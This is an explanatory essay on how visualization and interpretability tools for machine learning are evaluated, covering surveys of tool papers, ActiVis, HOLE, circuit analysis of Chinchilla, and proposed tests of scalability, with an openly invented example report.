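Subramonyam and Hullman, in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined tools for machine learning. They combined 259 papers from an earlier survey with 155 from a keyword search covering 2020 to 2022. To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive visualization, explain how users could change some part of a model or its development, state design goals, and include an evaluation. Of the 414 papers, 76 met these conditions, and the researchers sampled 52 of them.

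The two coders both read the same five papers to develop their codes. They then divided the full set, one taking 27 papers and the other 25, and spent two to three hours on each paper. For every insight a paper reported, they noted the data and model behind it, the knowledge it required, and any action that followed. The sample includes nine tools discussed in earlier sections: the confusion wheel, Blocks, ConceptExplainer, CNN Explainer, LSTMVis, TopoAct, CNNVis, AEVis and Summit.

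Most of the papers used well-known datasets. Nine used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10, six used the MNIST handwritten digits, six used other examples from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, three used Yelp restaurant reviews, and three used synthetic data. A familiar dataset makes a tool's findings easy to check, but it can favour tools that rediscover known patterns. The developers of one tool found that MNIST was too simple to help much with diagnosing or improving a model.

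Twenty of the tools were for convolutional networks, eight for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and seven for methods that use decision trees. No other category had more than three papers, and none was for transformers. The field has since changed. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* that 19.6% of 184 papers from 2016 to 2025 concerned transformers or large language models. The survey of 52 tools is therefore a better guide to tools for image classifiers than to tools for language models.

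Many of the 52 papers presented their tools as suitable for large models or datasets, yet often listed the number of classes or concepts as a limitation. Stated limits included 20, 100 and 1,000 classes, and 40 and 100 concepts. Other papers expressed their limits in features, instances, feature maps (the activation maps of a convolutional network), nodes in a pooling layer, or dimensions. A user can't easily compare a tool limited to 100 classes with one whose limit is given in hidden dimensions.

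Subramonyam and Hullman do not count how many papers stated a limit or tested one. They do count the forms of evaluation, and a paper could use several:

| Form of evaluation | Papers out of 52 |
| --- | --- |
| Case study or worked example of an analysis | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| Inspection of the tool's own output | 16 |
| Speed or quality of an algorithm | 10 |
| Users' performance, such as time or accuracy | 8 |
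| Visual comparison with another technique | 5 |

At most eight papers can therefore contain a measured limit on readers' time or errors. The number may well be lower, since a paper can report how quickly users finished a task with only one amount of data.

These evaluations often relied on a few people who were close to the project. In forty of the papers, between 2 and 20 experts helped work out what the tool should do. In three papers, the authors served as the experts. Several teams, including the CNNVis team, later asked the same experts to evaluate the tool. An expert who helped design a display already knows how to read it, so a case study with that expert provides little evidence of how much a newcomer could read.

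The survey also examined what happened after somebody gained an insight from a tool:

| What the paper described | Papers out of 52 |
| --- | --- |
| An action that an expert carried out | 15 |
| An action that only the authors carried out | 12 |
| A possible action that nobody carried out | 15 |
| No action | 10 |

Nineteen papers described or quantified an action's effect on the modelling pipeline, the process of preparing data and building a model. Most of these reported a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence of an effect, even though the sample included only papers that explained how their tools could bring about change.

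### What the counts say about the tools

These counts do not show that the tools fail, because a paper that doesn't measure user performance leaves open whether users would do well or badly. The expert who used CNNVis to find the cause of his stalled training got a real improvement. This one case shows that a tool can help, but not how often it helps or whether the expert would have found the cause sooner by other means.

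Not every tool is meant to change a model. Twenty-five of the papers emphasised interpreting or assessing a model's behaviour. CNN Explainer, also in the sample, is meant to teach beginners, so a lower error rate would not measure its success.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept case studies as a reasonable method for exploratory work, but they object to papers that use a few favourable cases to support general claims about improving models. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) quotes Subramonyam as saying that researchers make such claims "without acknowledging their limitations and constraints". The counts support this criticism of the claims much better than they would support a judgment of the tools themselves.

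The researchers chose depth over coverage in their sample and say their analysis is not comprehensive. They do not explain how they picked 52 papers from the 76, and they report no measure of agreement for the papers that only one of them coded. They required each paper to include an evaluation, which excluded the least tested tools, so evaluations may be even rarer in the field as a whole. They also left out papers mainly about trust and fairness, which may use different methods.

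Xing and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from their larger set of papers. They found that 60.3% of the papers reported concrete actions supported by the tool, and another 12.5% reported actions that users took outside it. They call their work "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. That claim is too strong, because an engineer can act on a visualization and make the model worse. Their coding scheme records the type of action and whether it took place, but not whether it improved the model. None of its 24 categories covers the sizes a tool can handle.

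Tests with people are also uncommon in research on explainable AI more broadly:

- *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. It looked for them only among the 253 papers that explicitly mentioned human studies or similar terms, so it may have missed some.
- *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, found user studies in 11% of the papers it surveyed. A language model did the coding, and the survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common.

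Of the 52 papers on visual tools, 34 report asking users for their opinions. Developers of these tools apparently consult people more often than other explainability researchers do, but they seldom measure how well people perform.

### What a paper should report

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers about such tools report seven things:

1. All datasets used in examples and evaluations.
2. All constraints on scalability and memory.
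3. How long users will need to learn the tool, and how long the experts in the case studies took.
4. Where users became confused or failed.
5. Statistics for the model, the pipeline and its deployment, before and after any changes that the tool inspired.
6. The settings of any preprocessing steps, and how the researchers arrived at them.
7. How much time and effort the researchers spent finding the insights they present.

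Some papers already report some of their tools' limits. The confusion wheel's designers reported an expert's late question about the histograms, which is useful to anyone planning to train new users. The LSTMVis paper notes that its authors explored many possible analyses before selecting their examples. Without that information, readers cannot tell how long an insight took to find or how many other analyses yielded nothing useful.

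The sixth item matters for tools that draw maps using t-SNE or similar projection techniques, as 16 of the 52 papers did. These maps can depend heavily on their settings. If a paper gives the settings but not how the researchers chose them, a reader cannot tell whether the clusters appeared on the first attempt or only after many.

A paper could satisfy the second item by stating a tool's constraints without testing them. Richer and colleagues go further, advising researchers to choose a scalability goal early and decide how to support it. They recommend describing the problem size, effort, resources and assumptions, and matching the amount of evidence to the strength of the claim. They also ask researchers to report when a solution does not scale, since this may encourage others to improve it.

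According to *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, papers should also report preparation time. A tool may respond instantly only because a computer spent hours preparing the data. Summit's designers reported both the preparation time and the machine they used.

No one has yet shown that these recommendations lead to better tools. Subramonyam and Hullman call their suggestions tentative because they did not evaluate them. Full reporting also takes space and effort, and reviewers may penalize researchers for admitting where their tool fails. Still, researchers already have the information needed for most of the seven items.

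### A model report for an imaginary tool

Suppose a team builds Shortlist, a tool that lists the learned features active in a language model when it gives a wrong answer. Users read the features' labels to find the one that caused the error. The team wants to know how long the list can be before users can no longer find that feature. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the report | Shortlist |
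| --- | --- |
| Size varied | 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 features on the list |
| Effort measured | Share of errors that users diagnose correctly, time per error, and time to draw the list |
| Resources | 24 engineers who had not worked on the tool, and a laptop with a 1920 × 1080 screen |
| Assumptions | One language model, English text, hand-checked labels, 15 minutes of training, and a minimum of 75% correct answers |
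| Point of failure | Between 32 and 64 features |

The team collects 50 wrong answers. The model corrects each one when the team switches off a single known feature. Each list contains that feature and a random selection of the others active at the time. Because the selection is random, longer lists do not have more obscure labels, as they did in the experiment with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, which made its results hard to interpret. Every engineer diagnoses ten errors at each list size, in random order. Across the group, each error appears at every size, so the short lists cannot benefit from having easier errors.

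| Features on the list | Correct | "Can't tell" | Median time | Time to draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 94% | 1% | 14 s | 0.1 s |
| 16 | 91% | 3% | 23 s | 0.1 s |
| 32 | 84% | 7% | 41 s | 0.1 s |
| 64 | 66% | 22% | 58 s | 0.2 s |
| 128 | 41% | 48% | 37 s | 0.2 s |

The team set the 75% threshold before the test, so it could not choose one that suited the results. Shortlist meets the threshold with 32 features but not with 64. A second round with 40, 48 and 56 would locate the limit more exactly. A faster machine would not help, because the computer can easily process 128 features. The median time falls at 128 because participants give up on the long list and answer "can't tell" nearly half the time.

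The report should also describe what goes wrong and the drawbacks of the obvious remedy. The engineers often overlooked features in the second column, which appears when the list exceeds 40 entries. Limiting the list to the 32 most active features would remove that column, but it would hide the responsible feature in 9 of the 50 errors, so users could not diagnose those nine from the shorter list.

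With these results, the team could claim that trained engineers can use lists of up to 32 features to diagnose this kind of error in this model. The results would not show that lists of 32 work for beginners, for poorly labelled features or for another language model. The 50 trials would take each engineer about half an hour, plus training. That is little time compared with the months a team may spend building a tool, although 24 engineers from outside the project could be hard to find.

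### Tools from 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether newer papers report limits better. Four searches for preprints on explanation tools from January 2025 onwards found about a dozen tools. This section discusses the four for which details of evaluation, size or limits were easiest to find, so it may make reporting look better than it usually is.

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool that shows newcomers how a fully connected network changes during training. In its evaluation, 31 participants compared the tool with six established ones, which is a stronger test than a case study alone. NeuroViz received the highest usability score, 80.97 out of 100, and over 70% of participants said the visualizations made training seem substantially more transparent. These ratings show that participants liked the tool, but they do not measure how large a network participants could follow.

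*Interpreto* (2025) describes a library for explaining transformers, with a gallery of interactive examples. It reports that small runs of its concept methods take minutes on an RTX 3080 graphics card, but "small" is too vague for a user to estimate how long a larger run would take.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool whose opening screen lists the number of tokens in the dataset, the size of the sparse autoencoder and the model's error rate. A histogram shows how often the features activate. Users can compare their own case with a published example, but the display does not show when a dictionary is too large to explore.

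Li and colleagues tested the fourth tool, ConceptViz, with users at only one size. Embedding Atlas, also from 2025, comes closest to the model report, but its developers measured only the computer's performance.

None of the figures from these five tools is a size at which readers began to fail. Five tools are too few to show whether this is typical. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of recent papers and record which sizes each paper's authors tested, what they measured, and whether they reached a point of failure.

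## Whether tools carry over to larger models and other kinds of data

People who want to use a published tool often have a larger model than the one in the paper, or a different kind of data. The claim that the tool will also work for them is a generalisation claim. It usually depends on four premises:

1. The tool gave valid insights on the models where its designers tested it.
2. The new model or data differs only in ways that the tool can absorb.
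3. The effort of computing, drawing and reading the display stays acceptable at the new size.
4. The explanation method stays faithful, so that the display still matches what the model does.

If all four premises are true, the tool should give valid insights in the new setting, but papers rarely test them all. For example, the claim in ConceptViz that the tool runs smoothly with a million features addresses only the computing part of the third premise. Small doubts also add up. If the premises are independent and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

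### ActiVis at Facebook

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for Facebook's machine-learning platform. Most earlier tools for neural networks were for images, but Facebook's models also used text and numerical data, sometimes all in one model. The designers therefore aimed to support every data type the platform did. They spent a year developing the tool with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists.

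ActiVis shows the activations of one layer as a matrix, with a column for each neuron and a row for each input or group of inputs. Darker circles mean stronger activations, and a group's row shows averages. Users can group inputs by almost any property, such as whether a question contains "What is". A t-SNE map next to the matrix shows each input as a dot. Users choose the layer from a graph of the model's operations.

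The evidence for the first premise comes from three Facebook employees, who each spent an hour with the tool's designers and explored their own models. One noticed that some neurons were never active and that some very different texts produced similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but the paper does not report whether the model improved. Kahng and colleagues left a long-term study of the tool's effect on training to later work. Such gaps are common. Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers, and only 19 described or quantified the effect of an action.

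All three employees worked with text, so the case studies provide little evidence about other data types. For numerical data, Kahng and colleagues describe a scenario they wrote after discussions with Facebook staff. In it, a scientist called Alice explores a model that ranks content, finds many inactive neurons, trains smaller models and gets better results. Kahng and colleagues expected this result but did not observe it. They find the scenario's resemblance to their other examples encouraging, but people who know what a tool can do will naturally imagine uses that suit it.

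The paper has no case study with images. It suggests that developers could group photographs with an object-recognition program, for instance by selecting all those with dogs. The groups would include that program's mistakes, which a user might blame on the model under study.

Facebook's staff also gave the designers of ActiVis reason to doubt that the tool works equally well with every type of data. The staff found text inputs much easier to understand than inputs made of thousands of numerical features, and some researchers found it more helpful to analyse the numerical inputs in groups. ActiVis supports this, but anyone who looks only at groups loses one of the tool's main attractions, the ability to compare groups with single inputs.

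The deployment is good evidence that the software can connect to many models. A developer has to add only three function calls. The time needed to compute the averages grows linearly with the number of inputs, and the designers tested the tool on datasets of up to 5 million training examples. But a program can compute a matrix for any type of data, even if nobody can learn anything from it.

New architectures were harder to support. An early version of ActiVis drew a block of activations for every operation in the model. Some models had close to a hundred operations, which made the display overwhelming, so the designers replaced it with a graph from which users could open the layers they wanted. The published version still did not support layers whose number of neurons varies with the input, for example with the number of words in a document. This matters for transformers, which produce an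 activation vector for every token. A developer could average the vectors to get a fixed number of columns, but the matrix would no longer show which word activated a neuron. Even then, a layer with 4,096 dimensions would have more than two columns per pixel on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

### HOLE with ten classes

HOLE, the topological tool by Athreya and Rosen, has much more detailed tests. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its 2026 revision includes experiments on size. HOLE analyses a layer in five steps:

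1. Run a labelled probe set through the model and record the layer's activations.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors. The default is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.
3. Apply persistent homology: link all pairs closer than a threshold, then raise the threshold until only one cluster remains.
4. Choose the threshold at which the clusters best match the classes, using a score of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity.
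5. Draw a flow diagram of the merging clusters, a PCA map with outlines around the clusters, and a heatmap of all the distances.

Purity is the share of points that have the most common label in their cluster. To calculate homogeneity, HOLE finds the largest number of points from each class that share a cluster, adds these numbers and divides by the total number of points. Suppose there are 20 cats and 20 dogs. If every animal is its own cluster, purity is 1 but homogeneity is only 2/40, or 0.05. If they all share one cluster, homogeneity is 1 but purity is 0.5. Both measures are 1 only if the cats form one cluster and the dogs another.

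Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention, using 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20 from each class. The photographs formed 199 clusters with a homogeneity of 0.05 in the first layer, and 33 clusters with a homogeneity of 0.87 in the last. The classes therefore became distinct only in the deepest layers.

This finding is well supported. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten random samples, and each time the last layer had nine or ten clusters after they hid the smallest ones. When they tested corrupted photographs, the strongest noise reduced the model's accuracy from 95.8% to 68.3%, and the average share of a class in its largest cluster fell from 87% to 37%. HOLE's results were repeatable and changed with the model's performance, as the first premise requires.

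### A thousand classes with one image each

The experiments on size varied three quantities separately:

| What varied | Range | What stayed the same | Time for the largest size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 50 to 2,000 | 10 classes | 39 minutes |
| Classes | 10 to 1,000 | 1,000 points, except for one run with 500 | 5 minutes |
| Width of the layer | 192 to 1,408 dimensions | 10 classes and 1,000 points | 20 minutes |

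Athreya and Rosen conclude that HOLE remains practical and legible up to at least 1,408 dimensions and 1,000 classes, as long as the probe set is small. The run times support the claim that it is practical to compute, but no run combined 1,000 classes with 1,408 dimensions. The test of layer width compared six different models, so it cannot separate the effect of a wider layer from the effect of a better model.

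The test with 1,000 classes has a more serious problem. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an average of one per class, and produced 947 clusters in the last layer, so nearly every photograph was a cluster on its own. Athreya and Rosen take this result as a sign that the number of clusters follows the number of classes. In the ten-class experiment, however, 199 clusters for 200 photographs meant that a layer had not separated the classes at all.

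With one photograph per class, HOLE cannot distinguish a layer that separates the classes perfectly from a layer in an untrained network. If no photographs are linked, each class has its own cluster, so purity and homogeneity are both 1 even if the network is untrained.

HOLE's experiments show that it groups classes less consistently when they have few examples. When some classes had more photographs than others, an average of 91–93% of the photographs in classes with at least 15 fell into the class's largest cluster, compared with 77–82% in classes with five or fewer. A class with very few photographs could disappear from the flow diagram when the user hid small clusters.

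HOLE analysed 1,000 classes in five minutes because the test did not add photographs as the number of classes grew. With 15 photographs per class, it would have to cluster 15,000 points. Clustering 2,000 points took 6.4 times as long as clustering 1,000, and if each further doubling multiplied the time by the same factor, 15,000 points would take about six days.

The heatmap reaches its limit much sooner. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that it becomes too crowded beyond about 500 points, which the 1,000-class test already exceeded. With 15,000 points, it would have 225 million cells and fill more than 100 screens at one pixel per cell. They recommend using a smaller representative sample, but that again leaves fewer examples of each class.

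### Who judged the display, and how many colours it had

HOLE's designers judged the legibility of its views themselves and did not run a user study, so nobody has measured whether readers can follow 947 clusters in a flow diagram.

The rule for choosing colours gives another reason for doubt. According to the paper's appendix, any two colours must be at least 0.2 apart in RGB space, where the amounts of red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1. A comparison of volumes limits how many colours can meet this rule:

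- Draw a sphere of radius 0.1 around each colour. The colours are at least 0.2 apart, so the spheres do not overlap.
- All the colours lie in a cube with sides of 1, so all the spheres fit inside a cube with sides of 1.2.
- Each sphere has a volume of (4/3)π × 0.1³, or about 0.00419, and the larger cube has a volume of 1.2³ = 1.728.
- Dividing 1.728 by 0.00419 gives about 412.5, so there can be at most 412 colours.

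The real maximum is lower, because spheres leave gaps between them and HOLE generates only fairly bright, saturated colours. The test had 1,000 classes and 947 clusters, so the program must have broken the rule or reused colours. Athreya and Rosen do not explain how they coloured the classes or the clusters. Readers would struggle with far fewer than 412 colours, since people's quick estimates of the number of classes in a plot become unreliable at about six.

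### HOLE's test on text

To show that HOLE also works on language, Athreya and Rosen used a version of BERT that labels each token as part of the name of a person, organisation, place or other thing, or as not part of a name. They sampled 150 sentences but analysed at most 75 tokens per run, or about 15 for each of the five labels. In the last layer, tokens with the same label formed recognisable clusters, as photographs of the same class had.

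The limit of 75 tokens was meant to keep the distance calculation manageable. But the same paper reports a run with 2,000 points that took less than 40 minutes, so a larger test on text seems feasible.

Athreya and Rosen describe HOLE as "model- and domain-agnostic". The BERT test supports only the narrower claim that HOLE can find a few labelled groups in text as well as in photographs, since the task was still to sort inputs into a small number of known classes. They acknowledge that they did not test models that generate text. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so 15 examples of each would require more than 750,000 points.

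### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

A display that is quick to compute and easy to read can still misrepresent a larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and tries to explain what they do, stays faithful. The team studied Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 used in a well-known earlier study.

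They examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. The model has to work out which answer is correct and then output its letter: A, B, C or D. Smaller models in the same family could not do this:

| Model size | Correct letter | Correct answer when scored by its text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
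| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. No tool could have revealed this mechanism in the smaller model, because the model didn't have it. Such differences are a problem for the second premise, since testing a tool only on small models doesn't show whether it can explain behaviour that appears only in larger ones.

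Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed them down as follows:

1. Calculate how much each component adds directly to the score of the correct letter, minus the average that it adds to the four letters.
2. Average the results over 128 questions and rank the components.
3. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for 80% of the positive contributions. This left 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks.
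4. Run the model on one question but replace the activations of these 45 components with those from another question. If the answer changes to the correct letter for the other question, the components carry the information that determines the letter.
5. Plot what the 32 heads attend to.

The 45 components make up less than 1% of the total, but replacing their activations recovered most of the model's performance. The researchers had to examine only 32 of the 5,120 attention heads closely. This is good evidence that existing methods can find important components in a much larger model while leaving researchers a manageable number to examine.

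The study covered only six subjects, on which Chinchilla did particularly well, and focused on how the model chooses a letter rather than how it knows the answer. Replacing the activations of the two components with the largest direct contributions, one at a time, also had much less effect than expected. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, though later parts of the model may have compensated.

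### An explanation that worked only for some labels

Finding the components was easier than explaining them. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and raise its score. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads represent each letter by its place in a list, such as "second item". They compressed the heads' query and key vectors to three dimensions, which did not harm performance on ordinary questions. If the three dimensions encoded only an item's place in the list, the compressed version should also work with other labels. They tested this by changing the prompts:

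| Change to the prompt | Result with three dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random letters such as O, E, B and P | About a third to a half of the performance recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Almost no contribution from these heads |

The result for numbers is hard to interpret because the whole model did badly on those questions. The result for random letters is clearer and suggests that the heads represent partly the place in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. The simpler explanation would have seemed complete if only ordinary questions had been tested.

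The method for finding components therefore carried over to a model 600 times as large, but the explanation of the heads only partly held for different letters in the same model. AEVis and attribution graphs need similar checks, because they also select influential parts of a network before a person interprets them.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports a similar complication in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and an Olmo model with 7 billion. When these models had to choose between unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, they at first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, then switched to the right letters in a late layer. Matching answers to letters evidently does not require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues had already suggested that small Chinchilla models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data. A difference between a small and a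 large model may therefore come from training rather than size.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, choosing an answer and connecting it to its symbol. Heads that look alike may belong to different stages. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies "decision heads" that, like Chinchilla's correct letter heads, attend from the end of a multiple-choice prompt, but they attend mainly to the text of the answers and not to the letters. According to the paper, they are closer to the Chinchilla heads that gather the content of the correct answer. A user who gave heads in both models the same name because they attend from the same position could misunderstand what they do.

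### Tools as design studies

Designers can reply that this standard is unfair to their tools. In a design study, researchers work with a group of experts on a practical problem, build a tool for them and report what they learned. A tool designed for three engineers isn't meant to work for everyone, but other designers can reuse the lessons without using the tool.

ActiVis supports this view. Its designers learned that engineers usually care about only a few layers, so the tool saves time and storage by preparing activations only for those. A designer working on much larger models could use this idea without copying its matrix view. A tool can also be worth trying on new data without evidence that it will work, if trying it takes little effort and the user checks the results.

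This is a good defence of building tools and publishing small case studies, but it doesn't support broader claims about the tools. Kahng and colleagues name generalising across teams and models as one of their main goals, and Athreya and Rosen say that HOLE generalises across domains. Readers may reasonably choose a tool because of these claims, so the claims need evidence from more than one setting.

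### What the 2026 survey covers

Xing and colleagues defend visual analytics more broadly, calling their survey "unequivocal evidence" of its merits. They describe the survey as covering more than 200 papers, but the final set has 184, selected from 255 candidates. All of them come from the IEEE VIS conference and present a working system with human interaction. Tools that failed before publication are missing, so the survey cannot show how often such tools succeed.

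The survey shows that researchers have built visual tools for many purposes. Classification appears in 43.5% of the papers, natural language processing in 21.7% and clustering in 17.4%. This variety supports the idea that visualization can be applied to many kinds of model. But the survey covers mostly different tools, each tested only in its own setting, so it cannot establish that any one of them would work on another tool's models and data.

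The figures on users' actions have a similar limit. Some papers report real actions, but 12% describe only actions that somebody might take, and 15.2% report none. Two people independently coded the same 41 papers and agreed 94% of the time, which is good evidence that the coding was consistent but does not make the papers' claims more reliable.

Xing and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that developers gain by having charts as well as summary statistics. Statistics discard a lot of information and raw data takes too long to read, they say, while a chart keeps more information than statistics and takes about as long to read. This is plausible for small models, but the survey did not measure reading time with and without charts. Charts may also take longer to read than statistics as models grow. An accuracy figure takes as long to read for 1,000 classes as for ten, but a confusion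 matrix has 10,000 times as many cells.

In 23 of the surveyed papers, people acted on what they had seen by working outside the tool, mostly by setting parameters, writing code or entering data directly. These cases often involved complex models. Xing and colleagues think the tools may not have supported heavy changes to models or very large datasets, but they add that some developers may prefer code.

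### Tests for size, architecture and data type

A convincing test would change one thing at a time:

| Claim | What to vary | What to keep the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool works on larger models | Layers, width or classes, one at a time | Architecture, type of data and number of examples per class |
| The tool works on other architectures | For example, a convolutional network and a transformer | Data, task and accuracy |
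| The tool works on other data | For example, photographs, text and tables | Number of classes, kind of fault and, if possible, architecture |

The test also needs a known right answer, which researchers could create by adding a misleading clue to each model's training data so that the model learns a specific fault. The clue could be a small logo that appears only in one class of photographs, an unusual word in text, or a table column that should be irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers could then remove the clue from new inputs to check that the model relies on it.

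People who do not know about the fault would then look for it, some with the tool and others with ordinary statistics and example inputs. The tool carries over if its users find the fault about as often and as quickly in the new setting as in the old one, and do better than the people without the tool. The same test checks whether the insights are valid and how much effort it takes to read them.

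A test of how HOLE scales could use 15 photographs per class with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and include an untrained network for each number of classes. If readers cannot tell the trained network's display from the untrained one's, the display does not show them what the network has learned.

The HOLE paper includes a partial test across architectures. Athreya and Rosen analysed a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the vision transformer and found that its classes were less distinct. But ResNet-50 was 89.5% accurate and the transformer 96.0%, so accuracy rather than architecture could explain the difference. Stopping the transformer's training early, at 89.5% accuracy, would make the comparison fairer.

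Faithfulness needs a separate test, because a display can reveal a planted fault and still misrepresent the rest of the model. Researchers can use an explanation to predict the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to develop it, then run the model to check. Lieberum and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the labels A, B, C and D with others. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the predictions become less accurate as models grow.

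Planted faults are probably simpler than many real ones, so a tool that finds them may still fail in everyday use. Good results would also apply only to the range tested. For example, a tool that passed with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would need another test before anyone relied on it for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.
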